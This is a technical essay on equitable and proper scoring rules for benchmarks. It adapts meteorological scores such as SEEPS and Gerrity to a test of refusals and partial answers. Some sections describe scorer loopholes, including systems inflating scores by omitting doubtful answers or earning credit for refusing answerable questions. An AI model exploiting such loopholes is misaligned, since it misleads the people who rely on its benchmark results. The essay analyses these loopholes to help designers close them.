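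SEEPS is equivalent to Gerrity's three-category score because each SEEPS penalty equals the Gerrity score for the correct output minus the Gerrity score for the output the system gave. A boundary that doesn't lie between the two outputs contributes the same amount to both scores and cancels. At a boundary between them, the wrong output scores −1, and the correct one scores P/(1 − P) or (1 − P)/P, depending on which side of the boundary it is on. The difference is 1/(1 − P) or 1/P, and averaging over two boundaries halves it, which gives the SEEPS penalties. When a model answers in full but should have refused, the difference between the Gerrity scores is 5.25 − (−1) = 6.25, as in the penalty matrix.

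Rodwell and colleagues noticed the three-category relationship themselves. Taggart and Loveday extend it to any number of categories by setting wₖ to 1/[(N − 1)Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)]. Each of the N − 1 boundaries then contributes 1/(N − 1) to a constant policy's expected penalty, so the total is always 1. LEPS doesn't belong to this family. When Taggart and Loveday rewrite its three-category matrix as penalties, the penalty for moving up one step is 3 from the lowest category and 9 from the middle one, but the penalty for moving up both steps at once is 15. In their family it would have to be 12, the sum of the two single-step penalties.

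A perfect model always has a SEEPS penalty of 0, but its Gerrity score can change with the mix of questions. Suppose another edition of the test happens to contain 58 questions that deserve a full answer, 28 that deserve a partial one and 14 that deserve a refusal, and the designers keep the old points. A perfect model's Gerrity score then rises to 1.19, because correct refusals earn so many points. This is why Rodwell and colleagues preferred SEEPS for tracking good forecasting systems. In their calculations, SEEPS results varied less from sample to sample than Gerrity's once expected skill exceeded 0.5, and varied more below that.

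### How much each boundary should count

Rodwell and colleagues started from a three-category penalty matrix rather than from Gerrity's averages. They set the penalty for correct outputs to 0 and the penalty for each constant policy to 1, which left one number undetermined. In the invented test, that number is the penalty for answering in part when a refusal was correct, and it could be anything from 0 to 10. At 0, a partial answer would always receive the same penalty as a refusal, and at 10 it would always receive the same penalty as a full answer. They chose the midpoint because it most heavily penalizes a system that never uses one of the outer categories.

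With this choice, a model that never refuses can score at most 0.5 on the invented test. If it answers in part whenever it should refuse and is otherwise perfect, its penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A model that never answers in full can also score at most 0.5.

The middle category has no such protection. A model that refuses whenever it should answer in part still scores 0.83 if it is otherwise perfect. Rodwell and colleagues saw no need to prevent this, since a weather model is unlikely to predict both dry days and heavy rain but never light rain. That reasoning doesn't apply to language models, because one could plausibly either answer fully or refuse. Designers who care about partial answers should therefore report how often the model gives one when it should.

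Designers can give one boundary more weight if they think it matters more, but they can't freely choose the ratio between the two errors at a boundary. At the refusal boundary, the penalty for a missed refusal must be nine times the penalty for an unnecessary one, because nine times as many questions should be answered as refused. The ratio comes from the base rates, not from any judgement about harm, and it affects which reply has the highest expected score when a model is unsure.

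### Plain partial credit

The simpler scoring rule that many designers would use for this test isn't equitable, because it gives different constant policies different scores. It awards 1 point for the right category, 0.5 for a category one step away and 0 for the opposite end of the scale. "Always answer in full" therefore earns 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, "always answer in part" earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and "always refuse" earns 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

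| Policy | 1 / 0.5 / 0 scale | 1 minus SEEPS penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always answer in full | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always answer in part | 0.65 | 0 |
| Always refuse | 0.25 | 0 |
| Random replies in the proportions 60/30/10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Never refuses but answers in part instead; otherwise perfect | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Answers 20 of the 60 full-answer questions only in part; otherwise perfect | 0.90 | 0.83 |

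The last two rows show that the scales can also rank good models differently. The model that never refuses scores higher on the simple scale, because it makes only ten errors and each is a single step. The model that is sometimes too cautious scores higher on SEEPS, because it can identify the questions it should refuse. Someone who thinks a missed refusal is no worse than an overcautious answer has reason to prefer the simple scale, but should publish the constant policies' scores next to the results.

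The simple scale favors the middle category. A policy that always chooses it earns 0.5 + 0.5p₂, where p₂ is the middle category's base rate, so it scores at least 0.5 on any mix of questions. It beats both of the other constant policies unless one of the outer categories makes up at least half of the items. If the shares were 35%, 30% and 35%, always answering in part would earn 0.65 and each of the other two policies would earn 0.50, even though the middle category is the rarest.

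According to Taggart and Loveday, a matrix equivalent to this scale led Gandin and Murphy to look for equitable scores. Gandin and Murphy objected that the matrix encouraged forecasters to predict near-normal rainfall more often than it occurred. An equitable matrix removes the guaranteed half marks, but forecasters may still use the middle category at the wrong rate. In Taggart and Loveday's simulation with three equally common categories, forecasters who aimed for the best Gerrity score used the middle one too rarely.

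### Cut points on a measured quantity

Rainfall amounts are continuous, so sorting days into dry, light rain and heavy rain requires two thresholds. Rodwell and colleagues call a day dry if it has no more than 0.2 mm of rain, a limit based on how weather stations around the world round their readings. They set the boundary between light and heavy rain separately for each station and month, so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain in the historical record. At Baoshan in China, 10% of July days are dry, so 60% count as light and 30% as heavy. At Formosa in Argentina, 80% of May days are dry, which leaves about 13% light and 7% heavy.

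The designer can put the cut points anywhere, provided that the weights use the shares of observations that actually fall in each category. These may differ from the shares the designer intended. At Sydney Airport, 64.8% of the 34,013 daily records that Taggart and Loveday used show no rain, and no cut point can divide identical values, so weights based on three equal categories would be wrong. Benchmarks that grade the share of subtasks an agent completes can have the same problem if many results are exactly zero.

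The cut points and weights must not come from the outputs of the system under test. Suppose a tester sorts a rain model's forecasts into categories at the model's own 60th and 90th percentiles. If the model doubled every amount, each forecast would stay in the same category, so the score would not change despite the error. If the model forecast 3 mm every day, both percentiles would be 3 mm and could not divide the forecasts into categories.

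Taking the weights from the system's outputs threatens the zero point more directly. Suppose the invented test used the SEEPS formula but took P₁ and P₂ from the model's replies instead of from the answer key. A model that gave full answers 55% of the time, partial answers 20% and refusals 25%, at random and regardless of the question, would have an expected penalty of 0.79. It would score 0.21 instead of zero, because the excess of refusals would make the penalty for a missed refusal much smaller.

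The fixed-points condition rules out weights of this kind, which leaves a choice between a long-term record and the observations in the test sample. According to Kluepfel, the US National Weather Service has tried both. From 1994, its marine programme used one fixed climatology for all areas and months. After its headquarters took over in September 2002, it calculated the matrix from whatever sample a user requested, and scores from small samples became volatile. Kluepfel raises the possibility of returning to climatology, tailored to the area and season, but notes that a changing climate can make an old record unrepresentative.

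Rodwell and colleagues chose the long-term record, partly because it fixes the penalties even for a single forecast. They required at least 150 daily observations for each station and month, which takes about five years of data. Designing a benchmark with a complete answer key is easier because the key contains the exact share of each category. Weights based on those shares give constant policies a score of exactly 0 on the full test, though not necessarily on parts of it.

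### Labels for free text

When the output is text, a person or a grading model reads each reply and assigns a label such as "partial answer", using written definitions as the cut points between categories. If the grader separates partial answers from refusals slightly differently from the people who wrote the key, a constant label still earns nothing, because its expected penalty depends only on each category's share of the key. However, good systems can no longer reach a perfect score.

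However, a grader may label the same text differently depending on the question. Suppose a model replies to every question, "This depends on your circumstances, and you may wish to consult a professional." A grader might call this a partial answer when the question is about tax and a refusal when it is about explosives. In the worst case, the grader labels it a refusal on exactly the ten questions that deserve one and a partial answer on the other 90. The model's penalty is then 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5, so it scores 0.5 even though only the grader distinguished between the questions.

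To guard against this, the designers can hide the correct category from the grader and write definitions that depend as little as possible on the topic. They should also send a few canned replies through the whole grading process before testing any models. If one of them scores clearly above zero, the fault is probably in the labelling and not in the matrix. (Graders can also disagree about whether a model has declined to answer at all, which affects tests of factual knowledge.)

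Graders often put replies they can't classify in a category called "neutral" or "unclear". If "unclear" is never the correct category for a question, it adds a row to the matrix with no matching column. If every reply in that row earned half a point, a model that was always vague would get half marks. The equal-score condition applies to every possible output, including those that are never correct, so the "unclear" row also needs an expected score of zero.

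### Refusals, blanks and invalid outputs

The same is true of empty replies, crashes and outputs that the scoring program can't read. What they earn often depends on the program's default setting. If the program records a missing reply as 0, the reply earns nothing on a scale of points but counts as perfect on a scale of penalties. If the program treats a missing reply as a refusal, a model that returns nothing earns 0.25 on the invented test under the simple partial-credit scale and 0 under SEEPS.

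One way to give blanks no credit under SEEPS is to give each one a flat penalty of 1. A model that always returns a blank then scores 0. But a model with some knowledge might improve its score by returning a blank. For example, if it assigns an 80% probability that a question should get a full answer, 20% that it should get a refusal, and 0% that it should get a partial answer, its best non-blank reply is a refusal. The expected penalty for refusing is 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, which is higher than the penalty of 1 for a blank.

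A safer method is to give a blank the average penalty of a random reply drawn in the proportions 60/30/10. That penalty is 0.39 if the correct reply was a full answer, 0.81 if it was a partial one and 5.25 if it was a refusal. These also average 1 over the whole test. A blank can then never beat the model's best reply, because its penalty is the average of the penalties for the three replies. Designers who want to discourage blanks can set a higher penalty. The score would then no longer be strictly equitable, since a model that always left blanks would score below zero, but it would still meet the no-credit requirement.

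One scorer for LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory over long conversations, can give credit for refusing answerable questions. Of the benchmark's 1,986 questions, 446 are adversarial, meaning that a system should decline to answer them. Answers are commonly scored with token F1, which measures word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026), a paper about a memory system of the same name, reports that the "official-style" F1 scorer used to test the system can credit a refusal if the reference answer doesn't appear word for word in the retrieved material. This makes sense for the adversarial questions, but on the other 1,540 it can credit a system for refusing when the retrieved material contained the answer in different words.

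If refusals earned credit only on the adversarial questions, a system that always refused would get 446 of the 1,986 right, or 22%. Under the rule Joshi describes, it could score much higher. A memory system that retrieved nothing would meet the condition for credit on every question, since the reference answer can't appear in an empty text. Joshi doesn't measure how much the rule inflated any actual score. Joshi also describes only one developer's testing software, so other LoCoMo results may not have this problem.

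Joshi's remedy, refusal-aware F1, scores every refusal as zero. A system that always refuses therefore gets no credit on the answerable questions, but correct refusals on the adversarial questions would also count as failures. So the metric works only if the benchmark scores the adversarial questions separately, and a system that always refuses would get full marks on those. The paper's headline LoCoMo results leave out the adversarial questions, so they are no evidence that the tested system refuses when it should.

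A benchmark can also leave missing items out of the average. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports this in the official evaluator for ConditionalQA, which tests whether models can answer questions from policy documents and state any conditions that apply. Xiao and Cai submitted the reference answers to all 285 development questions and scored 1. When they replaced one answer with a wrong one, the score fell to 284/285. When they deleted that answer instead, the score stayed at 1, because the evaluator divided by the number of answers submitted, not the number of questions.

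Dropping an item has the same effect as giving it the system's own average score. A system therefore gains nothing on average by omitting answers at random, but it does gain if it can identify its doubtful answers and omit those. For example, a system with 200 right answers and 85 wrong ones would score 70%, but leaving out 40 of the wrong ones would raise its score to 82%. A system that submitted nothing would get an error because the evaluator would divide by zero.

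Xiao and Cai's revised evaluator counts each missing item as zero. It also distinguishes a missing item from an explicitly empty list of answers, which a ConditionalQA system uses to mark a question as unanswerable and which can earn full credit. Files with a prediction for every question, including a published set that Xiao and Cai checked, score the same under both versions, so the flaw need not have affected earlier results. The revision closes the loophole for omissions but doesn't make the score equitable, because a system that always submitted an empty list would still get credit on every unanswerable question.

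The same audit also describes a scoring program that misreads outputs. One task in LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, asks how much tax someone owes. The scorer deletes decimal points, so it reads "$259,487.13" as nearly 26 million dollars and marks it wrong, although the reference answer is $259,487. When Xiao and Cai corrected the scorer, the share of answers it accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

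The scorer also reads a reply with no number as 0. This does no harm only because a second bug makes the scorer reject every answer when the correct amount is zero, as it is in four of the 96 test cases. Fixing only the second bug would have given a model that returned nothing a score of 4%. Xiao and Cai avoided this by requiring the reply to contain an actual zero.

### Categories without an order

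Gerrity's method needs categories with a definite order, and it may be unclear whether they have one. In ShARC, another benchmark in Xiao and Cai's audit, models either answer a question about a rule or request clarification. It is simpler to treat these replies as unordered. Placing the request for clarification between "yes" and "no" would give a model some credit for asking when the answer was "yes", but asking an unnecessary question is a different kind of mistake from giving half an answer.

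When categories have no order, no wrong output is closer to correct than another, so it is natural to give every wrong output on an item the same penalty. Let b(y) be that penalty when the correct category is y, and let p(y) be the base rate of y. The average penalty for always outputting x is the sum of p(y)b(y) over every category except x. This average can be the same for every x only if p(y)b(y) is the same for every category, so the penalty must be inversely proportional to the base rate. With N categories, constant policies get an average penalty of 1 if b(y) = 1/[(N − 1)p(y)]. For three categories with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.83, 1.67 and 5. One minus the average penalty is balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the separate categories), rescaled so that constant policies get 0.

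The multi-category version of the Peirce score, which Kluepfel lists among the equitable scores, also gives no credit for near misses. It subtracts from the system's accuracy the accuracy that random outputs in the same proportions as the system's would achieve, then divides by 1 minus the sum of the squared base rates. Before the division, this is equivalent to awarding 1 − p(x) points for a correct output x and −p(x) for a wrong one, where p(x) is the base rate of x, so any constant policy averages zero. With more than two categories, the score differs from rescaled balanced accuracy. Suppose a system puts every item from the rarest category into the most common one and is otherwise perfect. If the categories have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the system scores 0.72 on the multi-category Peirce score and 0.50 on rescaled balanced accuracy. Rescaled balanced accuracy is the better choice for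 a designer who wants every category to count equally, however rare.

An even simpler rule would award 1 point for a right answer and −1/2 for a wrong one. Rodwell and colleagues give this as the matrix for the three-category Heidke score and note that it is equitable when the categories are equally common. But if the categories had shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, always choosing the most common one would earn an average of 0.4 points.

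Wind directions form a circle, so there is no lowest or highest category from which to start counting boundaries. Kluepfel says that the National Weather Service needed a separate method for wind direction, and cites one from 1993 that assumes all directions are equally common. Under that assumption, any penalty that depends only on the angle between the forecast and observed directions is equitable, because every constant forecast produces the same mix of errors. If most winds come from the west, "always west" will have a lower expected penalty than the other constant forecasts, so the designer will have to adjust the penalties to the base rates.

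## What an equitable score rewards

An equitable score gives no credit, on average, to a system that ignores its input. The scoring matrix also affects which reply a system chooses when it has read the input but is still unsure.

### The best reply for an uncertain system

Suppose that a system has read an item and believes with probability r that the correct answer is "yes". Under the usual matrix for the Peirce score, with base rate p, its expected points are

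- r(1 − p)/p − (1 − r) for answering "yes";
- (1 − r)p/(1 − p) − r for answering "no".

The expected score for "yes" minus the expected score for "no" is r/p − (1 − r)/(1 − p), which is positive exactly when r is greater than p. The system should therefore answer "yes" whenever its belief r exceeds the base rate p. If p = 0.05 and r = 0.06, "yes" earns 0.06 × 19 − 0.94 = 0.20 points on average and "no" earns −0.01, so the system should say "yes" even though it thinks "no" is 94% likely to be correct.

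Accuracy rewards "yes" only when r is above 0.5. Someone who knows the loss from each kind of error would use those losses to set the threshold instead. If a miss has loss m and a false alarm has loss f, "no" has an expected loss of rm and "yes" has an expected loss of (1 − r)f, so "yes" is better when r exceeds f/(f + m). Accuracy weights the two errors equally, while the Peirce score weights a miss (1 − p)/p times as heavily as a false alarm, which is 19 times when p = 0.05. Taggart and Loveday prove that a rule with one fixed penalty for misses and another for false alarms is equitable only if the penalties have this ratio.

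An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A system examines 1,000 X-ray images, of which 50 show a fracture, and sorts them into three groups:

| Group | Images | Images with a fracture | Share with a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Doubtful | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Clear | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |

This example assumes that the system's probability estimates match the shares in the last column, and that both policies use those estimates. A strict policy reports a fracture only for the suspicious images, with an accuracy of 96.6% and a Peirce score of 0.55. A broad policy also reports one for the doubtful images, which adds 16 hits and 144 false alarms. Accuracy falls to 83.8%, below the 95% for never reporting a fracture, but the Peirce score rises to 0.72.

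With three ordered categories, the best reply under SEEPS is the middle category unless the system gives one of the outer categories a probability above its base rate. On the invented test, the correct replies are 60% full answers, 30% partial answers and 10% refusals. Suppose that, for one question, a model gives these replies probabilities of 55%, 33% and 12% of being correct. The expected penalties are 1.16 for a full answer, 1.06 for a partial answer and 0.95 for a refusal. The model should therefore refuse, although it thinks a refusal is 88% likely to be wrong.

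For unordered categories, different equitable scores can reward different replies. Rescaled balanced accuracy rewards the category with the highest ratio of belief to base rate, while the multi-category Peirce score rewards the one whose belief exceeds its base rate by the most. If the base rates are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the beliefs are 40%, 42% and 18%, the best reply is the third category under rescaled balanced accuracy and the second under the Peirce score.

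### One rain forecast, nine climates

Taggart and Loveday's first experiment is a calculation about an imaginary band of showers that crosses a continent. At each of nine places on its path, a forecaster sees a 65% chance of some rain, a 23% chance of more than 5 mm and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The places differ only in climate, with the chance of rain on an ordinary day ranging from 10% at the driest to 90% at the wettest.

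The forecaster has to name a single amount for each place. Her beliefs have a mean of 2.9 mm and a median of 2.5 mm everywhere, but under two equitable scores for single amounts, the best forecast ranges from 11.6 mm at the driest place to 0 mm at the wettest.

These scores behave like a series of yes/no questions about whether rainfall will exceed 1 mm, 2 mm, and so on. Forecasting an amount means answering "yes" for all smaller amounts and "no" for all larger ones. For the score to be equitable, the threshold for answering "yes" must be the base rate, so the forecaster should answer "yes" for every amount that is more likely than usual to be exceeded at that place. At the driest place, her probability of exceeding an amount stays above the usual probability until 11.6 mm, where both are about 1.1%, so she should forecast 11.6 mm. At the wettest place, a 65% chance of any rain is already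 lower than usual, so every answer is "no" and the forecast is 0 mm.

The amount at which the forecaster's probability drops from above the usual one to below it is a *crossing point*. If there is only one, Taggart and Loveday show that it is a best forecast under every score in their family, which includes the Peirce score, Gerrity's score and SEEPS. (When the score uses categories, any amount in the same category will do.)

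There can be two crossing points if, for example, dry weather and heavy rain are both more likely than usual. The best forecast is then at one of them, and which one depends on how the score weights the boundaries and on the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose the base rates for dry weather, light rain and heavy rain are 70%, 20% and 10%. Under SEEPS, a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 75%, 5% and 20% should forecast heavy rain, but one who believes they are 75%, 14% and 11% should forecast dry weather.

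Equitability alone doesn't guarantee that a crossing point is the best forecast. LEPS is equitable, but when three categories are equally common, a forecaster who gives them probabilities of 5%, 65% and 30% gets the best expected score by forecasting the highest category, even though the only crossing point is the middle one.

When Taggart and Loveday scored forecasts for the nine places with SEEPS, the best forecast was heavy rain at the four driest, light rain at the next two and a dry day at the three wettest. They also tried a matrix equivalent to the 1 / 0.5 / 0 partial-credit scale, under which the best category is the one containing the median. That choice depends much less on the climate.

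An equitable score is reasonable here if the aim is to test whether the forecaster noticed unusual weather, since a 65% chance of rain is remarkable in a desert. But someone who wants to know how much rain to expect could not use the resulting forecasts without looking up the local climate. Taggart and Loveday add that SEEPS would reward a weather model that follows atmospheric movements well but produces rain too often in dry climates and too rarely in wet ones.

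### How often each category should appear

Gandin and Murphy hoped that equitable scores would stop forecasters from predicting near-normal rainfall too often. Rodwell and colleagues claimed more broadly that equitability encourages a system to forecast each category as often as it occurs, because always forecasting the most common category no longer earns credit. SEEPS also penalizes a wrong forecast of a common category more heavily than a wrong forecast of a rare one. Rodwell and colleagues hoped this would encourage developers to build models that can produce every kind of weather.

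Taggart and Loveday's second experiment tests the claim about frequencies. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both normally distributed. The forecaster knows the exact probabilities and can forecast either the mean, which is best here under the partial-credit scale, or the crossing point, which is best under Gerrity's score. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the standard deviation of her forecasts as a multiple of that of the outcomes, and the share of her forecasts that fall in the middle of three equally common categories.

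| | Spread, hard to predict | Middle category, hard to predict | Spread, easier to predict | Middle category, easier to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1.00 | 33% | 1.00 | 33% |
| Forecasts of the mean | 0.45 | 66% | 0.89 | 37% |
| Crossing-point forecasts | 4.24 | 8% | 1.62 | 21% |

The predictable part varies half as much as the unpredictable part in the "hard to predict" columns, and twice as much in the others.

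Gandin and Murphy were right about the partial-credit scale, which leads to twice as many middle forecasts as there should be when the outcome is hard to predict. But Gerrity's score leads to about a quarter as many as there should be. The crossing-point forecasts are closer to the outcomes in only one of the four comparisons, the middle category when prediction is hard. Rodwell and colleagues show that a forecaster gains nothing by using a single category, but not that using every category at its natural frequency earns the best score.

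A forecaster could match the frequencies exactly by drawing each forecast at random from her own beliefs. She would then score worse on average under both kinds of rule, because many of the draws would be worse choices than her best forecast. A physical weather model does something similar when it simulates one possible future, which may be why Rodwell and colleagues expected realistic frequencies from a good model. Neither experiment involves a real forecasting system, so they show which behaviour the scores reward but not how far developers have moved towards it.

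### Two meanings of hedging

Some meteorologists also recommend equitable scores for discouraging hedging, but they don't all mean the same thing by "hedging". *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) describes the older sense, in which a forecaster hedges whenever her forecast differs from her judgement. The concern is that she might misreport her belief to get a better score.

This definition works for stated probabilities, where proper scoring rules remove any gain from misreporting, but it is awkward for yes/no forecasts. Hogan and colleagues report Jolliffe's argument that a forecaster's real belief is almost always a probability, so any flat "yes" or "no" differs from it and is in some sense a hedge. It is more useful to ask which *directive* the score rewards, meaning the instruction for turning a belief into a reply, such as "answer 'yes' if the probability is above 50%".

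Rodwell and colleagues start from the older definition but ask whether developers could improve a system's score by relabelling some of its forecasts at random. Under SEEPS, changing a few "dry" forecasts to "light rain" lowers the penalty only if "dry" forecasts come true less often than dry days occur. Similar conditions apply to the other changes between neighbouring categories, so random relabelling helps only a very poor system. Rodwell and colleagues found that LEPS lacks this protection.

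The X-ray example shows that each side is right about its own kind of hedging. Under the strict policy, 960 images get the answer "no fracture". Changing 160 of those answers to "fracture" at random lowers the Peirce score from 0.55 to 0.46 on average. Changing the answers for the 160 doubtful images instead raises the score to 0.72, because this choice uses the system's information about each image.

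Taggart and Loveday accept the result about relabelling. They object to calling SEEPS resistant to hedging in the older sense, as North and others did in 2013, because forecasters submit a category, not their probabilities, and the score rewards a particular way of turning those probabilities into a category. They recommend avoiding the word "hedging" and instead describing how the best forecast depends on the forecaster's beliefs and on the climate. They also recommend that anyone who claims equitable scores "discourage bias in forecasting", a phrase they quote from Rodwell and colleagues, first define the bias.

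### Is every constant policy equally bad?

The argument for giving all constant forecasts equal scores assumes that they are equally unskilled. Taggart and Loveday argue that this confuses skill with *discrimination*, which is how far a system's outputs differ between items with different correct answers. Constant forecasts have no discrimination, but some have better *calibration*, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the X-ray example, stating a 5% chance of fracture for every image would be well calibrated and stating 60% would not, though neither would help to tell one image from another.

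Similarly, a hospital that had to choose a constant reply would care whether it got 50 missed fractures or 950 false alarms. Giving both policies the same score is a choice to measure only discrimination. Taggart and Loveday would therefore drop the word "unskilled" and say that an equitable score treats all systems with no discrimination alike. To measure skill, they suggest comparing a system with the best constant forecast for the application. Jolliffe and Stephenson had made a similar proposal for probability forecasts, requiring a system to beat the best unskilled forecast.

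Unless all random and constant forecasters get the same expected score, a random forecaster can rank above one with a little skill, as Hogan and colleagues warned. That is a fault in a benchmark meant to measure discrimination, but it may be the correct ranking for someone choosing a system to use. For example, the broad X-ray policy discriminates far better than the constant answer "no fracture", but it makes 162 errors and the constant answer makes 50. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the hospital would be better off with the constant answer.

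### How the mix of items sets the costs

The Peirce score weights misses and false alarms according to the share of correct answers that are "yes", so a benchmark designer who adopts the score also adopts that weighting, perhaps without noticing. If 5% of the correct answers are "yes", a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. At 20% it counts as much as four, and at 50% the two errors count equally. At 80%, a false alarm counts as much as four misses. If the designer chose the mix of answers for convenience, these weights don't reflect the harm that the errors cause.

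The base rate also affects what a well-informed system should believe about each item, and under the Peirce score the two effects cancel. The system should answer "yes" whenever the evidence is more typical of "yes" items than of "no" items, whatever the base rate. The base rate therefore doesn't affect H − F, but a policy can look better on a balanced test than it would be in use.

If a tester rebuilds the X-ray benchmark with 500 fractures and 500 normal images, and the system sorts each kind as before, the doubtful group will contain 160 fractures and about 76 normal images. Reporting a fracture for the whole group now maximizes accuracy as well as the Peirce score. But in a hospital where only 5% of images show a fracture, 90% of the fracture reports for this group would be false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to miss a fracture than to take a second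 look at a normal image, which the benchmark's designer may never have considered.

### Stating costs openly

The alternative is to choose the costs first. The designer sets m and f, publishes them, and calculates the average cost per item:

pm(1 − H) + (1 − p)fF.

If a fraction p of items have the answer "yes", and the penalties are m for a miss and f for a false alarm, then answering "no" to everything incurs an average penalty of pm per item, and answering "yes" to everything incurs (1 − p)f. These are equal only if m/f = (1 − p)/p, which is the ratio the Peirce score uses. With any other ratio, one constant policy has a lower penalty than the other, so the score isn't equitable.

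The score can still meet the no-credit requirement if the designer puts the zero point at the cheaper constant policy:

score = 1 − (system's cost)/(cost of the cheapest constant policy).

A perfect system gets 1 and the cheapest constant policy gets 0. The other constant policy gets less than 0, and no random policy has an expected score above 0. For the original X-ray benchmark, with the cost of a false alarm set at 1, the scores are:

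| Cost of a miss | Answer "yes" above | Strict policy | Broad policy | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | −3.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.32 | −2.24 | 0 | −18.00 |

The first row is the Peirce score. When a miss counts only four times as much as a false alarm, the strict policy becomes the better one.

The baseline has to be the constant policy with the lowest total penalty, rather than a coin toss. With a penalty of 4 for each miss, tossing a fair coin for each answer would incur a total penalty of 575 over the whole test, while always answering "no" would incur 200. If the designer set the zero score at the coin's penalty, always answering "no" would score 1 − 200/575 = 0.65.

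Designers can apply the same method to ordered categories by choosing a penalty for each error at each boundary. In the invented test of full answers, partial answers and refusals, suppose a designer thinks a missed refusal is three times as bad as an unnecessary one, rather than nine times as bad, as under SEEPS. The designer could set the penalties at the refusal boundary to 3 for a missed refusal and 1 for an unnecessary one, and both penalties at the full-answer boundary to 1. The expected penalties are then 0.7 for always answering in full, 0.9 for always answering in part and 1.5 for always refusing, so always answering in full should score zero.

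A score with stated costs can hide a system's ability. Suppose another system can separate the doubtful images from the clear ones but never finds any that are more likely than not to show a fracture. With equal costs, its best policy is to answer "no" every time, which scores 0, the same as a system that can't tell the images apart. The designer can avoid this by publishing the Peirce score beside the cost-based one, along with H, F and the base rate, so that readers can calculate the result for their own costs.

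## Stated probabilities: proper scoring rules and the constant forecast

A system that states a probability lets each user decide how much weight to give each kind of error. In the X-ray example, a hospital that sees a 10% chance of a fracture can decide whether the image needs a second look. Benchmarks for such systems mostly use proper scoring rules, which favour honest statements of probability. Constant forecasts don't all earn the same score under these rules, and whether any of them gets credit depends on which score the designer sets as zero.

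### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose a forecaster states a probability r that an event will happen, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared error (r − y)². The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is −log r if the event happens and −log(1 − r) if it doesn't. Both are penalties, and a benchmark averages them over all forecasts. A forecast of 80% gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, the logarithmic penalties are 0.22 and 1.61.

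A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other statement gives a worse expected score. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q but states r. The expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's statement doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (r − q)² is zero only when r = q, so stating any probability other than q gives a higher expected penalty.

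The logarithmic score is strictly proper too, but it gives an infinite penalty to someone who states 0% for an event that then happens. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that forecast events, avoids this by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which caps the penalty at 6.9. With this floor the score is not quite proper, because on a yes/no question someone who thinks the event has less than about a 0.27% chance does better, on average, by stating 0% than by stating their true belief.

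The linear score, |r − y|, looks reasonable but is not proper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and states r expects a penalty of q + r(1 − 2q), which falls as r rises if q is above one half. If q is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the linear score is equitable when the base rate is exactly one half, since every constant forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.5.

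### What constant forecasts earn

If the base rate is p, the same algebra gives a constant forecast of r an expected Brier penalty of (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The table uses a base rate of 20%. Its last two columns convert the Brier penalty into skill scores, each using a different baseline.

| Constant forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Skill, with 20% as baseline | Skill, with 50% as baseline |
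|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | Infinite | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.80 | Infinite | −4.00 | −2.20 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper but not equitable, because different constant forecasts have different expected penalties. Under both scores, the base rate has the lowest expected penalty of any constant forecast. This follows from propriety, since a forecaster who knows only the base rate minimizes the expected penalty by stating it.

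The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. The usual reference is a constant forecast of the base rate p, which has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). With this reference, no constant or random forecast can have an expected skill above zero, so the Brier skill score meets the no-credit requirement, although it is not equitable.

A weaker baseline gives constant policies credit. If the designer sets the zero at the penalty for always stating 50%, a system that always states 20% scores 0.36, and one that always states 0% scores 0.20. On the X-ray benchmark, where 5% of images show a fracture, stating 5% for every image would score 0.81. A random baseline is weaker still, because picking each probability at random between 0 and 1 gives an expected Brier penalty of one third, whatever the base rate. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper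 about another forecasting benchmark, gives this figure as a reference point beside published results. If the zero were set at one third, even a constant 50% would score 0.25.

Meteorologists have considered weaker baselines because a weather model with a little skill can score below zero. They often run a model several times with slightly different starting conditions and state the share of runs in which the event occurs. With five runs, the stated probability can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and chance variation between runs adds to the penalty. Müller and others proposed comparing such a model with a random set of the same number of runs. With five runs and a base rate of 20%, that baseline has an expected penalty of 0.192, so always stating 20% would score 0.17.

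In their 2004 slides *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, Jolliffe and Stephenson show that the random runs could score slightly better by producing the event less often than it occurs. In the same example, a rate of 12.5% would lower their expected penalty to 0.1875, still worse than the 0.16 for a constant 20% forecast. A designer can publish a comparison with random runs to show how much the small number of runs raises the penalty, but the zero point has to stay at the base-rate forecast if constant policies are to get no credit.

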